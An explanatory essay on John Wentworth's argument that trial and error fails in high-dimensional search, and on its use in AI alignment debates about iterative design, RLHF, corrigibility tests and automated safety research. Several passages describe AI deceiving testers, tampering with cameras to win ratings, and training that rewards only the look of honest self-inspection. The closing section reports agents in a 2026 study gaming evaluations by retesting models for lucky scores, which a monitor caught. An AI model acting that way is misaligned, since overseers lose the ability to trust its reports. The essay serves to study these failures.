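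Wentworth also mentioned budgets, which involve every part. The mathematical idea of duality helps more with these than the maze suggests. Suppose the ten parts of a design share a weight limit and their benefits add up. Each part's best setting depends on how much weight the others use, so all ten interact, but only through the total weight. If each part has ten settings, you can measure the benefit and weight of every setting with 100 tests. You then choose a penalty per kilogram and give each part the setting with the highest benefit after subtracting the penalty for its weight. If the design is too heavy, you raise the penalty. You are now searching over one number instead of 10¹⁰ combinations, although with only ten settings per part you may miss the best combination.

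### What the dispute settles

The reader's view resembles one the psychologist Donald Campbell defended decades earlier. *Without Miracles* quotes Campbell's claim that a process of blind variation and selective retention is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". It also warns that some versions of the theory may be true by definition. The reader's version may be one of them, since following a recipe, asking an expert and picking at random all count as exploring or exploiting. A theory that fits every way of choosing can't explain why some ways take 500 tries and others take 50 billion billion.

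It also doesn't follow that a method discovered by trial and error works by trial and error. Another commenter noted that being produced by simulated annealing is different from carrying it out. People may have discovered long division by fumbling, but a child who uses it doesn't guess at the answer. Once a method has been found, others can learn it without repeating the search. Heintz makes a related criticism of Campbell, for assuming that science proceeds by blind variation and selective retention.

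The reader is still right that Wentworth hasn't explained where the first useful constraint comes from. Alternating between paths and walls requires rough paths to start with, and Wentworth allows that some of the search at each stage may be random. Simon had already taken the position that human problem solving involves nothing more than trial and error mixed with selectivity, which comes from past experience and from signs of progress during the search. His view is consistent with both the reader's claim that decomposition requires no mysterious extra faculty and Wentworth's claim that trial and error alone would take far too long.

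### Designs that only have to be adequate

The reader who defended guess-and-check for low standards also thought that optimization describes engineering poorly, because engineers usually want a design that works and don't need the best one. They choose a general type, such as a cantilever or suspension bridge, divide it into smaller problems, and continue until they have something they can build. If they have more time, they compare several options at each stage. Wentworth again answered that they merely stop sooner.

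In the design with ten parts, random guessing succeeds much sooner when more settings of each part are adequate. If only one of the ten settings works for each part, one random design in 10¹⁰ succeeds. If three work, about one in 170,000 does. If nine work, about 35% of random designs succeed, and three guesses are usually enough. But with a thousand parts, all of which must be adequate, random guessing needs about 6 × 10⁴⁵ tries even if nine of the ten settings work for each part. Testing the parts separately would take about 1,100 tries.

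The reader's description of engineering is a good description of decomposition, so it supports Wentworth's main claim more than it undermines it. The reader also pointed out that once engineers commit to a cantilever, they search only among cantilevers, even if a suspension bridge would have been better, and argued that slack would let them explore the alternatives. Wentworth agreed about the choice of bridge, but thought most of the reader's other examples, such as having to use a component that is cheap because everyone else uses it, were simply additional constraints.

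### Deciding what to test

In another comment, Wentworth applied the argument to randomized controlled trials, which randomly assign people to a treatment or comparison group. He argued that most of the evidence for a successful treatment comes before the trial, when researchers pick it out from the vast number of things that don't work. In his view, the trial then takes researchers from a hunch to near-certainty.

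For example, suppose one compound in a million cures a disease. A typical trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 16. For a compound chosen at random, that raises the chance that it works to only about 1 in 62,500. If earlier research has narrowed the field to ten compounds, one of which works, a positive result raises the chance from 10% to 64%. Raising the chance from one in a million to 50% takes about 20 bits of evidence, and a positive result from this trial supplies four. A larger trial with a stricter threshold would supply more.

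Trials are still just as important, because the calculation assumes that the earlier evidence is sound. Much of that evidence may share a mistake, such as confusing a cause of the disease with one of its effects. Randomization protects against that kind of mistake, which a longer record of the same observations would not correct.

### A few variables out of billions

Wentworth developed the lesson for research in *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, published in January 2021. He imagines early scientists studying how fast a sled slides down a slope. For all they know, the speed could depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon and the footsteps of distant foxes. After much effort, they find that if they keep a dozen variables the same, the sled reaches the same speed every time. So they learn that the billions of other variables don't matter once those twelve are fixed.

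The twelve variables screen off everything else, meaning that once you know them, nothing else tells you more about the speed. The moon might still affect the speed, but only by affecting the snow. Let Y be the speed, Z the twelve variables and X anything else. The information X adds about Y once you know Z can't exceed your remaining uncertainty about Y, that is, I(X;Y|Z) ≤ H(Y|Z). If Z determines Y completely, both are zero.

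Wentworth contrasts two biologists. One tests whether a compound makes yeast grow faster. The other notices that apparently identical yeast cultures grow at very different rates, and checks possible causes one by one until finding that the age of the starting cells explains most of the difference. Wentworth thinks the second kind of research is usually worth more in the long run, because later researchers can reuse the result.

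A reader had expected the essay to explain how scientists avoid wasting time on implausible hypotheses. Wentworth admitted that it ignored this question completely, and that nobody can guess and check billions of variables. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁹ ways to choose twelve variables from a billion. The search is much easier if fixing each relevant variable makes the results visibly steadier. Scientists could then fix half the candidates at once, check whether the results became steadier, and keep halving. That would take about 30 tests per variable, or 360 in all. Nobody can hold half the universe constant, but using a standard sled on a standard slope fixes many variables at once. The search is harder when variables matter only in combination, because fixing just one of them may make no difference.

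One commenter gave the real example of Clair Patterson, a geochemist whose measurements of the lead in a meteorite kept coming out too high. He found lead in the glass vials, the water, the wall paint, the solder in the desk, and finally his own hair. The search took years, but he could test each suspected source separately, and removing some of them visibly lowered the readings.

### Objections from medicine and measurement

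Some readers doubted that a few variables are enough outside physics. One pointed out that most drugs fail in clinical trials, even though companies choose targets that appear to control the disease. Wentworth replied that companies often choose targets that are only correlated with the disease. His example was amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. He said he knew of no compelling evidence that these plaques cause age-related memory problems, and he cited a count in which one of 244 Alzheimer's drugs tested between 2002 and 2012 succeeded.

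The example is weaker than he suggests. Mutations that affect amyloid cause early-onset Alzheimer's in some families, which is good evidence that amyloid plays a causal role in at least those cases. Lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid, later slowed patients' decline modestly in a large trial. A failed drug doesn't show that its makers mistook a correlation for a cause, because the target can be a real cause but only one of many, or one that matters mainly before symptoms appear. Another reader noted that much medical research tests only whether one treatment helps one condition, and that doctors can find the result useful without knowing everything else that affects the condition.

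Knowing the relevant variables may also leave most of the work undone. Wentworth thinks finding them is usually the hard part, since a handful of variables can be explored by trial and error. A physicist replied that researchers know roughly which variables a theory of quantum gravity should contain, but have failed to find such a theory in more than fifty years.

The measurement objection is that the other billions of variables do affect the sled, but too little for the instruments to register. A radar gun that reads to the nearest mile per hour can't distinguish 10.1 from 10.2. Small effects can also add up. A million tiny influences that vary independently mostly cancel out, so their total is typically only about a thousand times the size of one, but if they all push the same way, it is a million times the size of one.

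Experimenters may also hold something constant without realizing it. If nobody has ever tried a sled in a vacuum, consistent results can't show that air pressure is irrelevant. Wentworth discusses this case and answers that a condition shared by every laboratory probably holds wherever people use the result. That is reasonable for predicting ordinary sleds, but less reassuring for a designer, who is often trying to build something outside what people have tested.

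Wentworth later described a mistake he had made in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*. He had been running experiments to increase sign-ups on a website, much like the owner in the original post. While trying to explain variation in the daily numbers, he checked the server's logs and found that the server slowed down badly during busy periods. A delay of 300 milliseconds cut the share of visitors who clicked through by 30%, and delays of several seconds cut it by more than 80%. Changes in this delay had caused some of the largest effects in his earlier experiments. For example, swapping two screens had seemed to help because it put an extra screen before the slow one and hid the wait.

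## What the argument implies for AI alignment research

*Everyday Lessons from High-Dimensional Optimization* is mainly about how people solve problems and doesn't discuss AI alignment. Later alignment writing seems to share the post's reasoning without citing it. Wentworth's main essays on whether trial and error can make AI safe don't mention it by name, and critics respond to those essays rather than the 2020 post.

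### Narrowing the search

Wentworth comes closest to applying the argument directly in a talk on the big picture of alignment. He builds intuitions about problems with many dimensions, then describes alignment as one of them. An AI could do an enormous number of things, and very few of them are compatible with human values. He says the central challenge is to get enough information about human values to narrow the possibilities to those few. He considers it mostly irrelevant whether there is one powerful AI or many.

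Information theory measures this narrowing in bits, and one bit halves the number of possibilities. If a share p of the possibilities is acceptable, narrowing the search to that share takes log₂(1/p) bits, so getting ten two-way choices all right takes ten bits. Checking one choice gives a whole bit, while a pass-or-fail test of a random design gives only about 0.01 bits on average, because nearly every random design fails. This restates the 2020 argument against random guessing in terms of bits.

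Wentworth thinks it may be feasible to specify human values this way because people learn most of the complexity in those values from experience. Because the genome is small, he estimates that the inborn part is no more complex than tens or hundreds of crude face detectors. If researchers could identify that part, an AI could learn the rest from the kind of data people grow up with. A reader objected that Stone Age values differed from modern ones, so the inborn part doesn't determine which values the AI would learn. Wentworth answered a similar point by saying that the AI would learn the values of the particular culture its data came from.

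Another reader doubted that information was scarce, since pointing a camera at almost anything in the modern world yields information about human values. The problem, in this reader's view, is that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI aim at any particular result. Wentworth first replied that lacking information and not knowing how to aim are the same problem, because information that can't narrow a search isn't really information about its target. The reader compared the situation to talking with someone who speaks another language, where you receive plenty of bits but have trouble translating them. Wentworth then agreed that getting enough bits is less difficult than getting bits that are really "about" human values. Counting bits therefore measures the size of the search without explaining how to carry it out.

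Rob Miles, who edited the video, asked how people ever accomplish anything if the space is so vast and things that both work and look as if they work are so rare. Wentworth said the question needed a whole essay. One reader suggested that most everyday problems involve few variables once people describe them well. For example, a manager can give instructions without specifying muscle movements. The reader added that people get many tries in science, as when a drug company tests thousands of compounds.

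Trying many plans helps only if the tests for them are good. Suppose one plan in 2¹⁰⁰ is good, and one in 2⁶⁰ looks good to people, including all the good ones. Someone who picked at random from the plans that look good would then have a one in 2⁴⁰ chance, or about one in a trillion, of picking a good one. Picking at random is unrealistic. A programmer who understands sorting, for example, is far more likely to write a working sorting program than someone who picks random code that passes a few tests. But the calculation shows that when nothing else guides the choice, a plan can look good to people and still almost certainly be bad.

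### When testing doesn't show the problem

Wentworth makes a different argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Iterative design means building something, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and repeating. It works in most technical fields, and he reasons that if it also works for alignment, people will probably survive powerful AI. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly ones where iterative design fails, and he concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those.

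To support that conclusion, Wentworth also needs to show that some other kind of research has a reasonable chance of working in the worlds where iteration fails. Research is valuable where it changes the outcome, and in some of those worlds nothing else may work either.

Wentworth mentions two familiar reasons why iteration might fail. An AI's abilities might jump so suddenly that the first design has to be right, or an AI might behave well to deceive the people testing it. Most of the essay is about more ordinary reasons, beginning with incentives to hide problems. For example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but also stop the software from reporting others, so it fails silently.

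Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI to give answers that people rate highly, corrects the faults people notice and favours answers whose faults they overlook, even if the AI is too weak to deceive anyone on purpose. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it makes the remaining problems harder to see. One objection is that large organizations hide problems all the time and everyone is still alive. Wentworth replies that killing everyone was hard with twentieth-century technology.

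People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works and he shares the plans, without having thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Asking an AI for the right questions doesn't solve this if people can't check its answers. A medieval lord might watch an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. If one adviser predicts an explosion and another predicts magical visions, the lord has no easy way to tell which adviser is more reliable.

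The last reason, which Wentworth takes from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is that people get what they measure. You can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and seeing which ones work. But trial and error alone won't let you help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick test shows whether you have succeeded. Wentworth argues that people in most fields know roughly what they want, while in alignment, working that out is a central part of the problem.

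### Little direction and bad feedback

The 2020 post is about feedback that exists but gives little direction, and the 2022 essay is about feedback that is missing or misleading. Either problem can occur without the other. Simon's non-defective safe gives the burglar accurate feedback but almost no direction. The amount of lead in petrol is a single variable, but a laboratory could have tested engines with every sensible amount and still missed the harm, which took decades to become clear.

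The arguments are connected when there is a deadline. A search can then fail just because it is slow, even if its feedback is accurate, so the number of dimensions matters. One reader of the 2022 essay pointed out that the underlying danger is an irreversible catastrophe, and Wentworth agreed. Iteration may eventually find a solution, but people get only a limited number of tries before the catastrophe. A sudden enough jump in AI abilities would leave them none. Slower progress allows more tries, though the problem keeps changing as AIs become more capable.

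Another reader thought that people can iterate on a general-purpose AI's components and the boundaries between them, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous parts, even if nobody can safely iterate on the whole system. This is decomposition, Wentworth's remedy from 2020. It works here only if the components behave in the finished system as they did in tests.

### The worlds in between

A reader objected that Wentworth sets up a false dichotomy between worlds where iterative design works and worlds where it fails. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. If alignment could turn out to be anywhere from easy to hard, research on methods like RLHF could be enough to turn failure into success in the middle of that range.

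Wentworth replied that companies will do the easy iteration anyway, as customers complain, engineers record bugs, and developers train away the faults they can see. Extra research on RLHF matters only if this ordinary work falls just short, which he thinks is very unlikely. He also admitted that he expects iterative design to fail in nearly all cases. The reader answered that if he is wrong about that, the most useful work may be in the cases where the outcome is close, even if they make up only 5% of the total.

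Suppose the difficulty of alignment runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Ordinary commercial work solves alignment up to a difficulty of 40, and extra research on feedback raises that to 45, which rescues 5% of worlds. If a more theoretical programme has a 2% chance of success in the 55% of worlds that are harder still, it rescues about 1%. If its chance is 20%, it rescues 11%. So to dismiss research on feedback, Wentworth has to argue that the alternatives would do better, as well as that such research helps in "only a thin slice" of worlds.

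In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), the alignment researcher and novelist Max Harms agrees with Wentworth that iterating towards a safe superintelligence would probably fail, but doubts that anyone can know this in advance. Harms imagines Yunna, a human-level AI that its developers have trained to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The training is imperfect, but Yunna thinks in readable text, and experts in security and in the inner workings of neural networks watch it closely.

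Harms groups the reasons for failure into three categories and guesses that sudden jumps in ability have a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception and hidden problems a 50% chance, and confusion about the goal a 70% chance. Harms calls this thinking out loud. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%, if the dangers are independent. But if a very careful team would tend to avoid all three and a careless team none, the same guesses allow a chance of success as high as 30%.

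Harms expects even a partly corrigible AI to search its own mind for flaws and report them. Wentworth replied that training can reward text that sounds like the result of such a search, but can't directly reward the search itself. Harms compared this to teaching algebra, where a student might pass one test by cheating or memorizing. But the teacher can set harder questions, ask for explanations and leave the room, and each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding.

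Wentworth thinks measuring one thing as a stand-in for another rarely works in practice. He argues that people often misunderstand the connection between the two so badly that the result is as likely to move their beliefs in the wrong direction as in the right one, in which case they would do better to ignore it.

If it really is a coin flip, Wentworth is right. But if a corrigible AI is even 1.5 times as likely to pass a test as an incorrigible one, passing ten independent tests multiplies the odds that it is corrigible by about 58. If all ten tests have the same blind spot, together they may provide no more evidence than one. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the tests would fail for different reasons. Wentworth's website experiments give some support to both sides, since the slow server misled him repeatedly but he discovered the problem by measuring something else.

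### Where direction comes from

In December 2024, Wentworth extended his criticism to the whole field in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his example, Alice studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, and she leaves the field when she realizes she is making no headway. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides to help a person judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he stays and keeps his funding. Wentworth argues that the field therefore fills with people like Bob over time, whether or not their work matters. He adds that many newcomers notice the hard problem, see nowhere to start, and switch to something easier.

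This resembles a search that follows a clear signal in the wrong direction. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see where to start on the hard problems. But he concedes that the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on, even if funding and careers select for easy work as he describes. He leaves the argument that they aren't to other essays.

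One critic called Wentworth's verdict on Alice's and Bob's topics massively overconfident, arguing that worst-case theoretical objections don't rule out a method that works on the AIs people actually build. For example, the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is thought to have no fast solution in general, but restricted versions do. The critic also pointed to experiments in which debate between language models led to more truthful answers, which nobody would have run if they had considered debate hopeless. On this view, researchers should turn theoretical worries into experiments on current models, see what fails, and use the results to propose something better.

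One later reviewer of the essay argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just people sensibly prioritizing problems they can make progress on. Another found the description of turning away from hard problems insightful, but thought good researchers can also make progress by following their curiosity.

The critics are right that such experiments are not blind search. Theory suggests what might go wrong, which narrows down what to test, so the 2020 argument supports this approach more than it counts against it. It remains unclear whether success with current models is good evidence about stronger ones. A debate experiment can show that today's judges benefit from today's debaters, but a much more capable debater might learn to persuade them of falsehoods.

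Christiano decides which direction to search in mostly without experiments. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between proposing an alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story in which it leads an AI to deceive people and resist correction. One such story is enough to reject the algorithm. The next proposal should prevent that failure, and he then looks for another way it could fail.

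For example, suppose an AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. The AI may understand the world better than they do and find a plan that tampers with the cameras, so the videos look wonderful whatever happens. AI assistants might point out the tampering, but perhaps it shows up only in the first AI's model of the world, which is too complex for them to explain. Christiano therefore considers a method that searches for models people can understand. As a counterexample, he imagines an AI that predicts everything from atoms, using a model that doesn't say which atoms make up the things people care about. This counterexample is inconsistent, because the AI would have to simulate in full detail the computer it runs on, but a less extreme version avoids that problem.

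Thinking of a way an algorithm could fail often takes less time than measuring how a trained model behaves, and one such failure story can rule out a whole family of algorithms. This resembles Wentworth's alternation between proofs and counterexamples. As Wentworth described in 2022, people using this method may find no failure story because they don't know what to look for. They may also reject algorithms that would have worked in practice.

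Christiano recognizes both limits. He expects experiments to reveal failures that nobody anticipated, and thinks there may be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work matters. Even if theory succeeds, he expects practical work to eventually need far more investment. He starts with theory because it is quick, but recommends doing theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

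### Searching with good measurements

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, shows how far iteration can get when the measurements are good. The study gave AI agents ten measurable problems to fix in small language models, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results. Each test took about half an hour of training on one chip.

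The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising a model from 40% to 70%, out of a possible 100%, scored 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

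The top method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they almost always reduced the bad behaviour in conversations where another AI invented new situations to provoke it. This is evidence against a strong version of Wentworth's claim about hidden problems. If training had only taught the models to satisfy the original benchmarks, the improvement should have disappeared in the new tests. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because gains from improving only one did not carry over.

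Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop a method for the same benchmarks. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero without failing the check on general abilities.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. With more attempts, the top score is also more likely to be high by luck. The comparison therefore shows the value of feedback at least as much as the quality of the agents' ideas.

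The researchers also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 where the agents chose their own starting points. The two groups did about equally well. Human knowledge may still be useful, because both groups read the same human research, and agents could abandon the idea they had been given after a fair try. In a separate test on flattery, the share of the gap closed was 29.4% with the initial literature review and 20.7% without it, but there was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be chance.

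The agents used existing knowledge to choose a promising region and quick tests to search within it, much as Wentworth recommended in 2020. For flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach, which came from an earlier paper. The training mostly relied on ordinary gradient-based methods, so the study provides little evidence about how well random changes would have done.

Even these measurements had gaps. The check on general abilities could miss a drop of around ten percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, yet every method passed. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent retested the same model, hoping for a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined cheater might have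 succeeded.

The researchers chose problems that already had public benchmarks. They note that the agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark. Other failures might appear only after days of independent work, so each test would take far longer than half an hour. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the released version's 72%, but the 65% score also came from an audit of the ten failures the researchers already knew about.
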